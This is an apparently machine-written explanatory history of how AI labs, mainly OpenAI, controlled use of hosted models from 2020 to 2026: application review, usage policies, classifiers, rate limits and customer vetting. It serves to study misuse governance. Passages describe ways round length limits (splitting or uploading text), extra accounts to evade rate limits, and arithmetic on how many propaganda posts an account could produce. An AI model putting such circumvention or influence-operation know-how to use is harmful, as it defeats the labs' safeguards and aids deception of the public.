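# How AI labs moved from approving each application to usage policies and classifiers, 2020 to 2026

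## Where a lab can control the use of a hosted model

A large language model is a program that replies to text or continues it. What it has learned is stored in its weights, a very large file of numbers. A company that trains such a model, usually called a lab, can let other people use it in two ways. It can publish the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. Or it can host the model, which means that it keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send text to the model and receive its replies.

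A lab that hosts a model has some control over how people use it. In 2020, OpenAI required developers to get its approval before launching any application built on its model GPT-3. It had dropped that requirement by November 2022, and leading labs now rely mainly on published rules, automated filters and account bans. Since 2025, they have gone back to vetting customers who want to use the capabilities the labs consider most dangerous.

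### The chain from lab to end user

The use of a hosted model usually involves three parties. The lab runs the model and offers an API (application programming interface), through which a developer's software sends text to the model and gets a reply. The developer is a customer of the lab who builds an application on the API, such as a homework helper. The end user is the person who types a question into the homework helper. In a lab's own products, such as ChatGPT, the lab is also the developer.

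*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), a chapter on how labs might deploy models safely, describes how a developer could use GPT-3 to build a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions. The developer's software puts each question into a template that opens with a few sample questions and answers. In one sample, the chatbot declines a question about an American election because it only does mathematics, and the developer hopes the model will follow that pattern. The lab receives the template along with the question, so it could notice if the developer loosened the template to make a general chatbot. The lab doesn't deal directly with the end user, so it has to work through the developer or act on the text itself.

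A lab can control the use of a hosted model at four points. Before sign-up, it can decide who gets an account based on the applicant's name, organisation and stated purpose. Before an application launches, it can check who will use the product, how open-ended it is and what the developer has done to prevent misuse. This is called application review. On each request, it can check the actual text with a classifier, a model that labels a prompt or reply as allowed or not. It can also limit how much text an application returns or how many requests an account sends. Afterwards, it can review an account's activity and warn, suspend or ban the customer, which is called account enforcement. The lab bases these decisions on its usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with its models.

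An early check can prevent harm, but the reviewer sees only the application as the developer presents it, and the developer can change the product the next day. An account's history shows what the account holder actually did, though by then the harm may have happened. A small team can read a few hundred applications one at a time, but nobody can read millions of requests, so the checks on requests have to run automatically.

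### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the decision to host

The choice between publishing and hosting became a public argument on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write coherent passages of a page or more. OpenAI published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It acknowledged that some researchers had the skill to reproduce the work, so it hoped only to delay equivalent models and limit the number of organisations able to publish one. In a follow-up that August, OpenAI reported that researchers at the University of Washington and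 the Allen Institute for AI had built GROVER, a similar model, and had also withheld its large versions.

Many academics thought the fear was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt, according to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. The online magazine The Gradient published an open letter calling for release, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, as well as a defense of the company. The defense, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, argued that AI research has no sustainable future unless researchers consider how others may misuse what they publish.

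OpenAI released GPT-2 in four progressively larger sizes over nine months and published the full model's weights in November 2019. Partners at Cornell University had asked people how credible they found the model's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72 for the next size down, so the last step seemed to add little. OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained GPT-2 further (fine-tuned it) on extremist material, including white supremacist and jihadist texts, and got models that wrote propaganda for each ideology. Once the full weights were public, OpenAI could not stop anyone from doing the same with the largest model.

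With GPT-3 the company kept the weights. On 11 June 2020 it opened an API in private beta, meaning that developers had to ask for access, and OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the models instead:

- Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so large and so expensive to run that hardly anyone except bigger companies could have used the weights anyway. An API would bring them within reach of small businesses.
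- An API would make it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI could not predict what people would build, so it preferred to start narrow and widen access over time. If an application turned out to be harmful, the company could withdraw access, and nobody can recall weights once others have copied them.

The arguments from money and size would also apply to much ordinary commercial software, but every later control depends on the ability to withdraw access. OpenAI tied this argument directly to GPT-2, saying that malicious use had been a key concern then and is hard to prevent once a model is published. Withdrawing access stops future requests but does nothing about text the model has already produced.

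### Structured access

Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access, meaning a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. It keeps the user from doing harm with the system and from altering or copying it to escape the limits. Controls on use can be built into the model or into the procedures around it. A lab that does not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want it for diagnosis. Controls on modification and copying protect those limits, and they are much easier to maintain when the user never has the model file.

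Shevlane's central argument is that a model's weights are both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. An API lets people use the model without giving them the weights, much as a keycard opens certain rooms of a building without giving its holder the plans. Releasing part of the information works badly by comparison, because no amount of it lets someone do only the good things. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive replies and so published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. He puts GPT-2 in the same class. Its smaller versions were less dangerous only because they were worse at everything, so he does not count that release as structured access.

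A lab can control the use of a hosted model only as long as it keeps the weights from leaking. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Shevlane addresses the objection that controlling access gives power to the labs, which also have a commercial interest in selling it. He answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules on who gets what access. He adds that publishing weights does not share out power in the way people assume, because users gain the freedom to use the model but no say over how others use it. This second point seems right only if someone outside the lab gets that say.

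His answer shows that outsiders could share control, but labs still hold most of it. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company writes and enforces the rules, and a customer who thinks it has made a mistake appeals to OpenAI.

### The later dispute over GPT-2

In 2025, OpenAI revisited its handling of GPT-2 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do all the cognitive work a person can) to arrive in a sudden jump. It had therefore thought the only way to prepare was to practise by treating existing systems, such as GPT-2, with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It now expects gradual progress and favours iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, seeing how people use and misuse it, and applying the lessons to the next one.

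In March 2025, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, accused the company of rewriting the history of that release. As Nolan reported, he argued that it was already iterative deployment, since OpenAI put the model out in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He wrote that none of this depended on expecting a sudden jump. He was more worried that people who urge caution would have to produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that a company would keep shipping until they did. He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

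The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI's stated fears were spam, fake news and impersonation, none of which depends on a leap to AGI. The company's later account is right, though, that OpenAI treated GPT-2 partly as a rehearsal. It finished the staged release to give developers of future, more powerful models a test case. The lack of observed misuse is limited evidence. OpenAI reported it in November 2019, when the full model was only just coming out, so the finding covered the smaller versions.

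### Other providers and downloadable models

These controls cover only the lab's own service. If one lab refuses a developer, the developer can apply to another, or can download an open-weight model, one whose weights its maker has published, and run it without going through any lab. Users can remove such a model's safeguards. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the sharing of weights as irreversible, and the model's maker cannot make people install a fix on copies they already have.

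How much a refusal achieves therefore depends on how far downloadable (open-weight) models trail hosted ones. The research group Epoch AI, using an index that combines many benchmarks, put the average lag at four months in early 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach earlier top scores. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

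The lag is somewhat longer in cybersecurity, one of the fields in which labs now vet customers. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported an estimate of four to seven months from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven. A lag of half a year only delays attackers, but the delay can be useful if defenders repair their software in that time. In a test that Epoch AI published the same month, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

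In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger one scored about 141 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5, which OpenAI released as a hosted model two days later. OpenAI evidently accepts that it cannot recall a weaker model after publishing its weights, and keeps its stronger models hosted, where it can still withdraw access.

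### Timeline

- **June 2020:** OpenAI opens the GPT-3 API in private beta. By September its launch page describes a mandatory review of each application before it goes live.
- **November 2021:** OpenAI (2021) removes the waitlist, with tens of thousands of developers already on the platform. It keeps the review before launch.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI stops requiring developers to register their applications, two weeks after it stopped making them wait for approval. It turns to a mix of automated and manual monitoring.
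- **February 2023:** OpenAI merges its rules on applications and its rules on content into a single set of usage policies.
- **2025:** OpenAI introduces an identity check for organisations that want certain advanced models, as Singh, in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*, reported.
- **2026:** In August OpenAI sets up two access tiers for approved cybersecurity defenders. In November it offers GPT-6 Cyber at first only to a small number of approved customers, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. The same month it begins to require prior approval for platforms that give third parties direct access to its models.

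## Approving each application before launch

In 2020, developers needed OpenAI's permission to try the GPT-3 API, and needed permission again before releasing a product built on the API to the public.

### From the waitlist to a decision

OpenAI put developers who asked for API access on a waitlist and reviewed them before letting them experiment, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021). Developers who got in could write prompts, build a prototype and show it to a few people without further approval.

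OpenAI required approval for every live application, and it counted an application as live once more than five people received the model's output. The developer's own colleagues counted toward that number, so even a private test inside a company could need a review. In *Exploring GPT-3*, a developers' guide published by Packt, Tingiris (2021) advised readers to study OpenAI's rules before putting much time into an app, because they could only find out for certain whether it would be approved by submitting it. According to the guide, a developer who launched without approval could lose access immediately and perhaps permanently.

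OpenAI's staff read the rule broadly. On the company's developer forum, someone posting as Cents asked whether it applied to software that formats documents without users interacting with the model. A staff member replied that it covered internal teams and outside testers, and even applications that used GPT-3 only to search text. Another developer in the thread wanted GPT-3 to read public comments and name the musicians they were about. The server would match each name against its own database and discard GPT-3's output, so users would never see it. The staff member still recommended a review, because a live application was using the output.

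The review began with a form called the Pre-Launch Review Request, on which OpenAI asked developers for:

- their name, company, website and LinkedIn profile
- a description of the application in no more than five lines, its main use and the API features it relied on
- the number of tokens they expected to need
- a video of up to two minutes for each feature, with several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate
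- the most text an end user could enter and the most the application could return
- the kinds of people who would use it, and the terms of any free trial
- their safeguards, such as rate limits, content filters, people checking the output, or a notice that AI had written the text

The video was the closest a reviewer came to seeing misuse before launch. Requiring a bad input made sense, because a reviewer would learn little from a demonstration in which every user behaved well. But the developer chose that input and could keep filming until the application handled it.

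OpenAI aimed to respond within two business days by approving the application, asking for more information or turning it down. In the forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples*, jkane asked whether reviewers cared how original an idea was. An OpenAI employee answered that the review's main purpose was safety, and that reviewers tried to explain a refusal so that the developer could change the product and get it approved. According to Packt's guide, the review also helped OpenAI and the developer plan for the computing capacity the application would need.

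### What the reviewers looked for

OpenAI published five questions that its reviewers asked about each application:

1. Is this a use that OpenAI currently supports?
2. How open-ended is the application?
3. How risky is it?
4. How does the developer plan to deal with misuse?
5. Who are the end users?

OpenAI singled out open-endedness as a key factor. An application was open-ended if it let people easily produce large amounts of text about whatever they liked. GPT-3 would continue almost any text, and developers made products from it by restricting its inputs and outputs. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with OpenAI staff, describes the extreme case, an application that simply passes its users' text to GPT-3. Such an application would give every user access to the whole model and make OpenAI's other access controls ineffective.

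OpenAI listed several ways developers could make text generation safer by making their applications less open-ended. They could keep an application to one subject, limit the length of inputs and replies, filter the output, restrict who could sign up, or have a person check each reply before it was used.

OpenAI's guidelines graded uses from those it almost always approved to those it did not allow, with a large group in between that it decided case by case. Extracting keywords from a passage was generally safe, and producing spam was forbidden. Shevlane gives social media posts as an example of the middle group, though in February 2021 OpenAI made clear that it would not permit generators of tweets or Instagram posts.

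For uses in the middle, OpenAI often attached precise conditions. A developer in the forum thread *Confused with the use case guideline* quoted the condition for tools that summarise text. OpenAI "sometimes" approved them if the input was at most 150 tokens, about a paragraph, and a content filter removed unsafe output. The developer asked whether the limit applied to everything a user submitted or to each request. If it applied to each request, an application could accept 600 tokens and send them in four pieces. In the thread that jkane had started, another developer noted that GPT-3 could answer questions about an uploaded document, so a user could also get around the limit by uploading a long text and asking for a summary.

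Neither developer was trying to cheat, but they could not tell from the rule what OpenAI was worried about, or whether their own designs were a problem. The second asked OpenAI to publish examples of past decisions, because an application in the grey area might have a good chance of approval or almost none.

### A fixed-answer bot and an open-ended chatbot

Tingiris's book walks through the review using a sample application called GPT Answers, which answers users' questions from a file of answers that the developer has written. Its narrow scope leaves users little room to get medical advice or racist jokes from it. The book judges the app "Almost-always approvable" under the guidelines, though this did not guarantee approval. It recommends making a few safety changes before submitting the app, to improve its chances.

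Raven was at the other end of the scale. Its developer described it in the forum thread *Safety guidance* as an open-ended chatbot, and hoped that it would one day handle anything a person could, including crisis intervention, education and medical support. It did badly on all five questions:

- **Supported use:** OpenAI's guidelines set a very high bar for general friendship bots, and ruled out flirtatious or romantic ones.
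- **Open-endedness:** Raven was meant to discuss any subject.
- **Risk:** The developer wanted it to help people in a crisis, when a wrong answer could do serious harm.
- **Safeguards:** The developer was still experimenting with a component meant to give Raven stable values.
- **End users:** The developer planned to add a voice interface, and expected that children might then talk to it.

An OpenAI employee replied that open-ended chatbots were a disallowed use. Other developers disputed this, and one quoted documentation in which OpenAI said it occasionally approved chatbots for social conversation if they had extremely strong controls on topics and types of response. In practice the two positions were close, because a chatbot with such strong controls would no longer be open-ended.

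The mathematics chatbot described earlier falls between GPT Answers and Raven, and OpenAI indicated in its documentation that such a bot would probably be acceptable. The developer's template limited the bot less strictly than a file of fixed answers would, because the model might not follow the template.

OpenAI objected to chatbots like Raven partly because of what they might say and partly because of how they might affect people. An answer on its forum, in *Is it allowed if I use the API*, gave three risks: users could become attached to the bot, misuse it, or lead it into subjects such as medicine and law. In another thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complained that these rules ignored context. The developer argued that a game character can't meaningfully give dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI probably banned romantic replies to avoid bad publicity.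 Someone else in the thread had built a general-knowledge chatbot without content filters. It gave good answers about where to go in Hawaii, but then claimed that using a plainly racist word was not racist.

The complaint about context seems fair. The main advantage of reading applications one by one is that a reviewer can treat a game differently from a medical service, and OpenAI lost some of that advantage when it ruled out whole categories in advance. The complaint about publicity is weaker, at least for companion bots. OpenAI worried about users becoming attached to them, which is a real effect, even if it also worried about its reputation.

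### What the review could prevent and what it missed

Reviewing applications before launch let OpenAI ask for changes before anyone had been harmed, while developers had a strong reason to accept them because they wanted to launch. OpenAI wrote in *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) that it reviewed all applications and required measures such as rate limits, user verification and human checks before they went into production. Shevlane reports that staff might also ask a developer to make users log in. A log-in doesn't stop a harmful request, but it lets the developer identify and block the sender. A classifier can stop a bad reply but can't make a developer add a log-in page.

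OpenAI combined these requirements with gentler methods. One employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, suggested thinking of developers as well-intentioned but lazy. If OpenAI gave them a safety tool that also helped their product, such as one that labels toxic output, most would use it voluntarily.

The workload was manageable at first. In March 2021, nine months after the launch, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, so OpenAI had approved about 35 a month, on top of however many it refused. But reviewers judged each application from a form and a few minutes of video, and GPT-3 was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. Even if the approved applications accounted for only half of that, each was producing about 7.5 million words a day on average.

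OpenAI knew about this gap and tried to narrow it. An employee whom Shevlane calls Robin said that staff from different teams met regularly to discuss the API. They would sometimes get test log-ins from a developer and try to misuse the application. OpenAI could also check automatically that an application still put the promised prompt in front of each query. These checks could catch a developer who changed the product after approval, but they were less useful against end users who did something nobody had thought to test.

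A reviewer can require safeguards only against misuse that someone has anticipated. In April 2021, for example, OpenAI found through monitoring that some players of the text adventure game AI Dungeon were using it to generate sexual stories about children. Robin told Shevlane that OpenAI had been early in looking for political content but was "somewhat surprised" by this case.

Some misuse never came before a reviewer. In the summer of 2020, Liam Porr, an undergraduate at Berkeley, wanted to show that GPT-3 could pass for a human writer. He got round the API waitlist by finding a PhD student who had access and agreed to run his prompts. For two weeks he published about one self-help blog post a day with very little editing, and one reached the top of the forum Hacker News. OpenAI did not step in, and Porr stopped when he felt he had made his point. He did not need approval to launch because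 he had not built an application.

An automated filter would probably have missed this too, so it should not count only against the review. As Porr told Shevlane, the posts looked like ordinary writing, and the problem was that readers did not know a machine had written them. Another of Shevlane's interviewees imagined posing as a researcher who studies fake news while running a fake news factory from the same account. A reviewer might have caught such an applicant by asking questions, but only if the applicant's lies were unconvincing.

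The main problem for honest developers was uncertainty. The developer who started the thread about chatbot rules said that their project had become disallowed halfway through development. Someone willing to deceive OpenAI would have been affected much less, because they could describe an acceptable product on the form and run a different one.

### How OpenAI dismantled the review

OpenAI removed the review in stages over about a year. It ended the waitlist on 18 November 2021, a few days after updating its content rules, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately. In January 2022 it simplified the guidelines for tools that write advertising copy and articles. On 9 March it reorganised the process as "App Review" and later replaced the long form with a simpler one. In June it sorted applications into categories, each with its own requirements.

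On 25 October 2022, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval before launching their applications. It still reviewed each application, but the review could now happen after launch. On a new App Registration form, OpenAI asked for a description of about two sentences and an unpolished screen recording of less than two minutes. Developers also had to confirm that they complied with its policy and were sending end-user IDs, codes that distinguish one user of an application from another.

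Two weeks later, on 9 November, OpenAI stopped requiring registration. In October it had already given up the power to stop a bad application before launch. Without registration, it also no longer had a list of what developers were building, and had to learn about most applications from their traffic.

Developers had mixed feelings about the October change. In the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, one recalled long delays under the old system, despite the two-day target, and was glad that developers could now assess themselves. Another worried about spending months on a product, only to learn after launch that they had misunderstood the rules. Despite the wait, the old system had given developers an answer before launch.

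#### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI said that progress on safeguards had allowed it to end the waitlist. It had trained models that followed instructions better, offered developers a free content filter, and built ways to monitor for misuse. OpenAI vice president Peter Welinder told Axios that the rate of misuse the company had identified so far was "really, really low". He also argued for learning from practice while the stakes were low, so that the company could build up its tools and staff before the stakes rose.

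The fullest explanation came in OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022). OpenAI had designed its guidelines and misuse detection systems around the dangers it expected, such as misleading political content and malware. It then detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products through spam and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not foreseen these uses or not expected them to be so common. It also admitted that it had been slow to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it.

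OpenAI wrote that it had ended the waitlist after gaining confidence in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. It was still working towards safety requirements that would address the risks without "excessive friction" for developers. In October 2022 it described its new approach as outcomes-based. It gave no reason in its changelog for replacing registration with monitoring that November.

The finding about unexpected misuse is good evidence for monitoring, because watching real traffic can reveal dangers a company did not predict, but it is weaker evidence for abolishing the review. OpenAI was already revising its guidelines every few months, so it could have added the new dangers and had its reviewers ask about them. OpenAI also did not say how many of the hundreds of actors had passed a review. If most were running approved applications, the review was failing badly, but if most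 were people experimenting with their own accounts, their misuse shows little about whether the review worked.

#### Cost, scale and competition

OpenAI probably also wanted to reduce the work of reviewing applications, though it did not give this as a reason. Staff had to read every form, and ending the waitlist had invited more customers, who would submit more forms. In Shevlane's interviews, Cameron said that OpenAI wanted technology to eventually do 95% of the work of monitoring in general, because it scales better than people do. The same argument applies equally to the review.

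Commercial pressure may also explain why OpenAI ended its waitlist. Axios noted that OpenAI was turning from a nonprofit research centre into a for-profit company partnered with Microsoft, and that ending the waitlist should help its business grow. In August 2021, three months before the waitlist ended, a competitor, the Israeli company AI21 Labs, had opened a slightly larger model to anyone who signed up, and advertised the contrast with GPT-3. The timing is equally consistent with a response to competition and with OpenAI's account that its safeguards had improved.

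ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, three weeks after OpenAI dropped registration. It would talk about almost any subject, and an OpenAI employee had told Raven's developer that this kind of product was disallowed. OpenAI ran ChatGPT itself, so no outside developer needed approval, and the company could watch the conversations directly. Still, continuing to refuse developers a kind of chatbot that OpenAI was offering to the public would have been awkward, though this does not show that the decisions to drop registration and launch ChatGPT were causally linked.

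### How AI21 and Microsoft handled approval

Robin told Shevlane that, as far as he knew, companies with APIs rarely reviewed products before they launched, and that OpenAI hoped to set a norm by doing so. Competitors borrowed OpenAI's rules. AI21 and the Canadian company Cohere had very similar usage guidelines, and Shevlane found that AI21's terms of use mistakenly linked AI21's own name to OpenAI's charter in many places.

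AI21 Labs adopted at most part of the review. Its *Usage Guidelines* let developers serve live users without further approval if they met certain conditions. No application could automatically post text where more than 100 people might see it. The first person to read a text had to know that a machine wrote it. An application with more than 100 users a month had to give them a way to report harmful output.

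AI21 also required every request to include at least 60 characters, or about ten words, of text the developer had written to produce the function the user wanted. This looks like a mechanical version of OpenAI's test for open-endedness, since it rules out an application that only passes on users' text. Software can check every request for this, which no reviewer could do. But ten words barely constrain what GPT-3 or a similar model will write, and a developer could meet the requirement with an instruction to answer anything.

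AI21 still required approval for large products, though. When it opened its service in August 2021, it capped the amount of text that developers could generate. Those who wanted to serve production-scale traffic needed a custom model, and the company manually reviewed every application for one. Smaller products could launch without this review. That seems a sensible use of reviewers' time, although a product with few users can still do serious harm.

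Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service Azure, reviewed applications at an earlier stage than OpenAI did. Developers had to apply and describe their intended use before they got any access, according to a company statement quoted by CIO Dive. OpenAI's reviewers had at least seen a video of a working product, but Microsoft was approving a plan, so it had to rely more on who the customer was.

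Microsoft also kept its system for longer than OpenAI. In July 2024, 20 months after OpenAI had dropped registration, Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* still restricted the service to approved enterprise customers and partners. They had to select every intended use from a list, and submit another form to add one later. Microsoft told applicants for its restricted services to expect an answer in five to ten business days, compared with OpenAI's two. Microsoft may have kept the system because a company that already has account managers and contracts with its customers can run one more easily than a company that sells to anybody with a credit card.

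By June 2026, Microsoft had dropped registration for most models on Azure, letting most customers build what they liked within its rules. Customers still need approval to use models it designates as Limited Access, turn off its content filters or change how it monitors abuse. They can adjust the strictness of the filters themselves, but only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme may ask to switch them off. Microsoft's cloud for American government agencies was slower to change. In September 2025, *Request access to Azure OpenAI Service for Azure Government Cloud* still required customers to register every use.

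The old test for open-endedness is still used in places. In August 2026, *Mitigation requirements*, from Databricks, a data company that resells access to OpenAI's models, still required customers to make sure that chat applications keep to a topic or draw on set material, so that users cannot ask the model for just anything. The customer is responsible for checking this. OpenAI's approval rule of November 2026 applies to platforms that offer direct access to its models, which are much like the bare wrappers its reviewers would have refused in 2021. Developers who only use a model to power an application's features do not need approval.

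## Limits on length, rate and volume

OpenAI's reviewers often approved an application only if it stayed within numerical limits. They could limit how much text a user entered, how much the application returned, how often one person could use it, and how many tokens it consumed in a month. OpenAI later found that limiting the length of replies did little to prevent misuse. It still limits volume, though now for billing and server capacity as well as safety.

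### The limits developers had to meet

In *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer asked about the limit of 150 tokens (about 110 words) for summarising tools, and took the reply to mean that OpenAI might approve splitting a longer text into several requests. If so, the limit did not restrict the total amount a user could summarise.

Limiting input may have made more sense as a way to stop users from repurposing an application. When OpenAI launched the API, it said people could "program" GPT-3 by showing it a few examples of what they wanted. A user with only 110 words has little room to add examples that would turn a summariser into something else. It fits this explanation that OpenAI's review form told developers to count only the characters the end user typed, not text their software added.

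Developers capped the length of the model's output with a setting called max_tokens, and the model stopped writing when it reached the cap. OpenAI could easily check this cap because the developers' software sent the setting with each request. Limits on individual users were harder to check because developers had to count each user's usage themselves.

In June 2021, a reply in the forum thread *Can i Launch an app for blog content creation?* quoted OpenAI's guidelines as limiting each end user to 9 generations a minute, 135 an hour, and 3 per action. A generation is one piece of text from the model, so a tool that offered three versions of a slogan at each click could allow each user three clicks a minute. A user clicking at that pace would reach the hourly limit in 15 minutes.

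OpenAI also gave each application a token quota. According to the review form, $100 bought just under 1.7 million tokens from davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, or just under 17 million from the smaller curie. Customers paid only for the tokens they used, so a developer had no financial reason to ask for a small quota. The quota was useful to OpenAI because a developer whose product grew had to ask for more. OpenAI listed quotas, rate limits and the review itself among the ways it monitored how people used its models.

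OpenAI banned some products altogether, such as generators of tweets and Instagram posts. In March 2021, two weeks after clarifying that ban, it added detailed requirements for the uses it decided case by case. In the June thread, a developer wanted to build a tool to help colleagues write blog posts and had no plans to sell it. Another user replied that the app could suggest ideas but could not write an entire post. The developer asked what sense this restriction made if the team could generate ideas and rewrite the results.

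Developers were also unsure how far the ban on social media content went. In the thread *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?*, a developer who understood that OpenAI barred posts that users could copy and paste asked about a tool that would improve a post as the user typed it. Someone replied that they did not think it would violate the rule's purpose, because users would have to supply the raw material. The distinction seems reasonable, although a propagandist could supply one message and ask for many variations.

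Developers sometimes had their own reasons to keep output short. On the software marketplace AppSumo, Dancing_Monkey (2021) asked the founder of a GPT-3 writing tool whether it could produce whole blog posts. The founder said that OpenAI's terms did not allow it, and that the tool also fixed its output length to make its pricing work.

### Why OpenAI limited the length of replies

OpenAI's main worry was influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert campaigns to sway public opinion. In earlier operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand. OpenAI wrote in March 2022 that it had therefore focused on long-form text at first and set maximum output lengths. A convincing article takes much longer to write than a one-line comment, so a model that wrote articles seemed likely to save a propagandist the most work. An application that returned only a paragraph at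 a time would save less, though its user could still join the paragraphs.

OpenAI then tested this theory by working with a small number of customers on long-form text, and found that output limits had little effect on policy violations. It came to believe that the greater risk might be short posts that amplify misleading content or get more people to engage with it.

The finding is one sentence in a footnote, and OpenAI did not publish how many customers took part, how long the pilot lasted, which output lengths it compared or how it counted violations. It also did not say whether it compared these customers with others who kept the old limits. Customers who agree to join an OpenAI pilot are unlikely to be running propaganda campaigns, so the result is weak evidence about determined propagandists. It is better evidence about everyday misuse, because the medical spam and racist role-play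 that OpenAI had found both fit easily into short replies.

OpenAI's changelog does not say whether the pilot was the reason it simplified its rules for copywriting and article-writing tools in January 2022.

### GPT-3 was best at short messages

Outside researchers published evidence about short posts ten months before OpenAI described its pilot. For *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns.

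GPT-3 did best at writing varied short messages on a single theme, such as climate change denial, and needed little human help. It also did well at developing a headline into a medium-length story, but the researchers got consistent results only after fine-tuning it. It was generally weak at keeping a narrative focused, which matters much less in a post of one or two sentences. An output cap therefore restricted the longer text that GPT-3 wrote less reliably and had no effect on the short messages it wrote best.

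The researchers also tested whether short messages could persuade. They had GPT-3 write messages about sanctions on China, and people selected which ones to use. The share of survey respondents who opposed sanctions doubled after they had seen five of the messages. The change may not last, and the human selection probably helped. But the result shows that a propagandist could influence what people say they think without writing long articles.

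CSET concluded that GPT-3's writing was too similar to human writing for defenders to rely on identifying who wrote a text. It recommended focusing on the means of spreading messages, such as fake social media accounts.

### How many posts a rate limit allows

An output cap has little effect on short posts. Suppose, for illustration, that one account may send 60 requests a minute and each reply may contain at most 150 tokens.

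- 60 requests × 150 tokens = 9,000 tokens a minute
- 60 requests × 60 minutes × 24 hours = 86,400 replies a day

Each reply has room for a short post, which *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates at about 40 tokens. If OpenAI had cut the cap from 150 tokens to 50, the account could still have produced 86,400 posts a day. Halving the rate limit would have halved that number, but the operator could have made up the difference by opening a second account.

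The cap does have one effect on volume, which is to limit how many posts an operator can get from one request. A 150-token reply has room for three 40-token posts, but without a cap an operator could ask for a hundred. A limit on tokens per minute can prevent that directly, without stopping an honest user from getting a long answer.

For comparison, the Russian group Cyber Front Z expected its employees to write 200 comments per shift, according to a report that Musser cites. At that rate, writing 86,400 posts by hand would take 432 shifts. Musser expects a language model to start saving a propagandist money when roughly a quarter of its posts are usable. Even at that share, the account's usable posts would equal the output of 108 shifts.

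In early 2023, OpenAI limited new paying customers to 60 requests a minute for their first 48 hours, then raised the limit to 3,500, according to *速率限制*, a copy of its rate-limit guide on a Chinese-language site. The table shows how many posts different limits would allow, assuming one post per request around the clock and no other limit.

| Who the limit applied to | Requests allowed | Posts a day |
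| --- | --- | --- |
| One end user of an approved application, 2021 | 135 an hour | 3,240 |
| New paying customer, early 2023 | 60 a minute | 86,400 |
| Paying customer after 48 hours, early 2023 | 3,500 a minute | 5,040,000 |
| Customer on the lowest paid tier, November 2026 | 5,000 a minute | 7,200,000 |

Musser estimates from public Twitter data that accounts linked to Russia had posted about 5 million inauthentic tweets by December 2021, though he considers this an undercount. One account at the 2023 limit could have generated that many tweets in a day if each prompt and post together totaled no more than 100 tokens.

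An operation that has people check every post would be limited by its reviewers' speed before it reached the rate limit. Musser assumes that a person can prompt the model and review its drafts two to ten times as fast as they could write posts, which comes to at most 250 drafts an hour. At 60 requests a minute, an account produces 3,600 drafts an hour, enough to keep more than 14 of the fastest reviewers busy, so a smaller team would not reach the limit. The rate limit mainly restricts operations that post without checking, such as spam or an attempt to drown out other people's conversations.

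A monthly quota can be much stricter than a rate limit. The review form gave 10 million tokens as an example quota, which is enough for 250,000 posts of 40 tokens each if prompts are not counted. At 60 requests a minute, an account could generate that many posts in three days.

Rate limits and quotas apply to an account, and an operator can open more than one, so their strength depends on the lab's checks on who is opening accounts. Musser does not calculate what volume limits would cost a propagandist, but he notes that opening a second account would get around them. He assumes that getting back in after a ban takes a worker between half an hour and two hours, at an average cost of about $7.

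### Usage tiers and spending limits today

OpenAI still limits volume, but it no longer has staff judge what each application needs. In early 2023, customers who wanted a higher rate limit had to fill in a form with evidence of their traffic and wait seven to ten business days. OpenAI advised customers without traffic data to release their product to some of their users first and collect data for ten business days. It said it most often rejected requests for lack of data showing a need.

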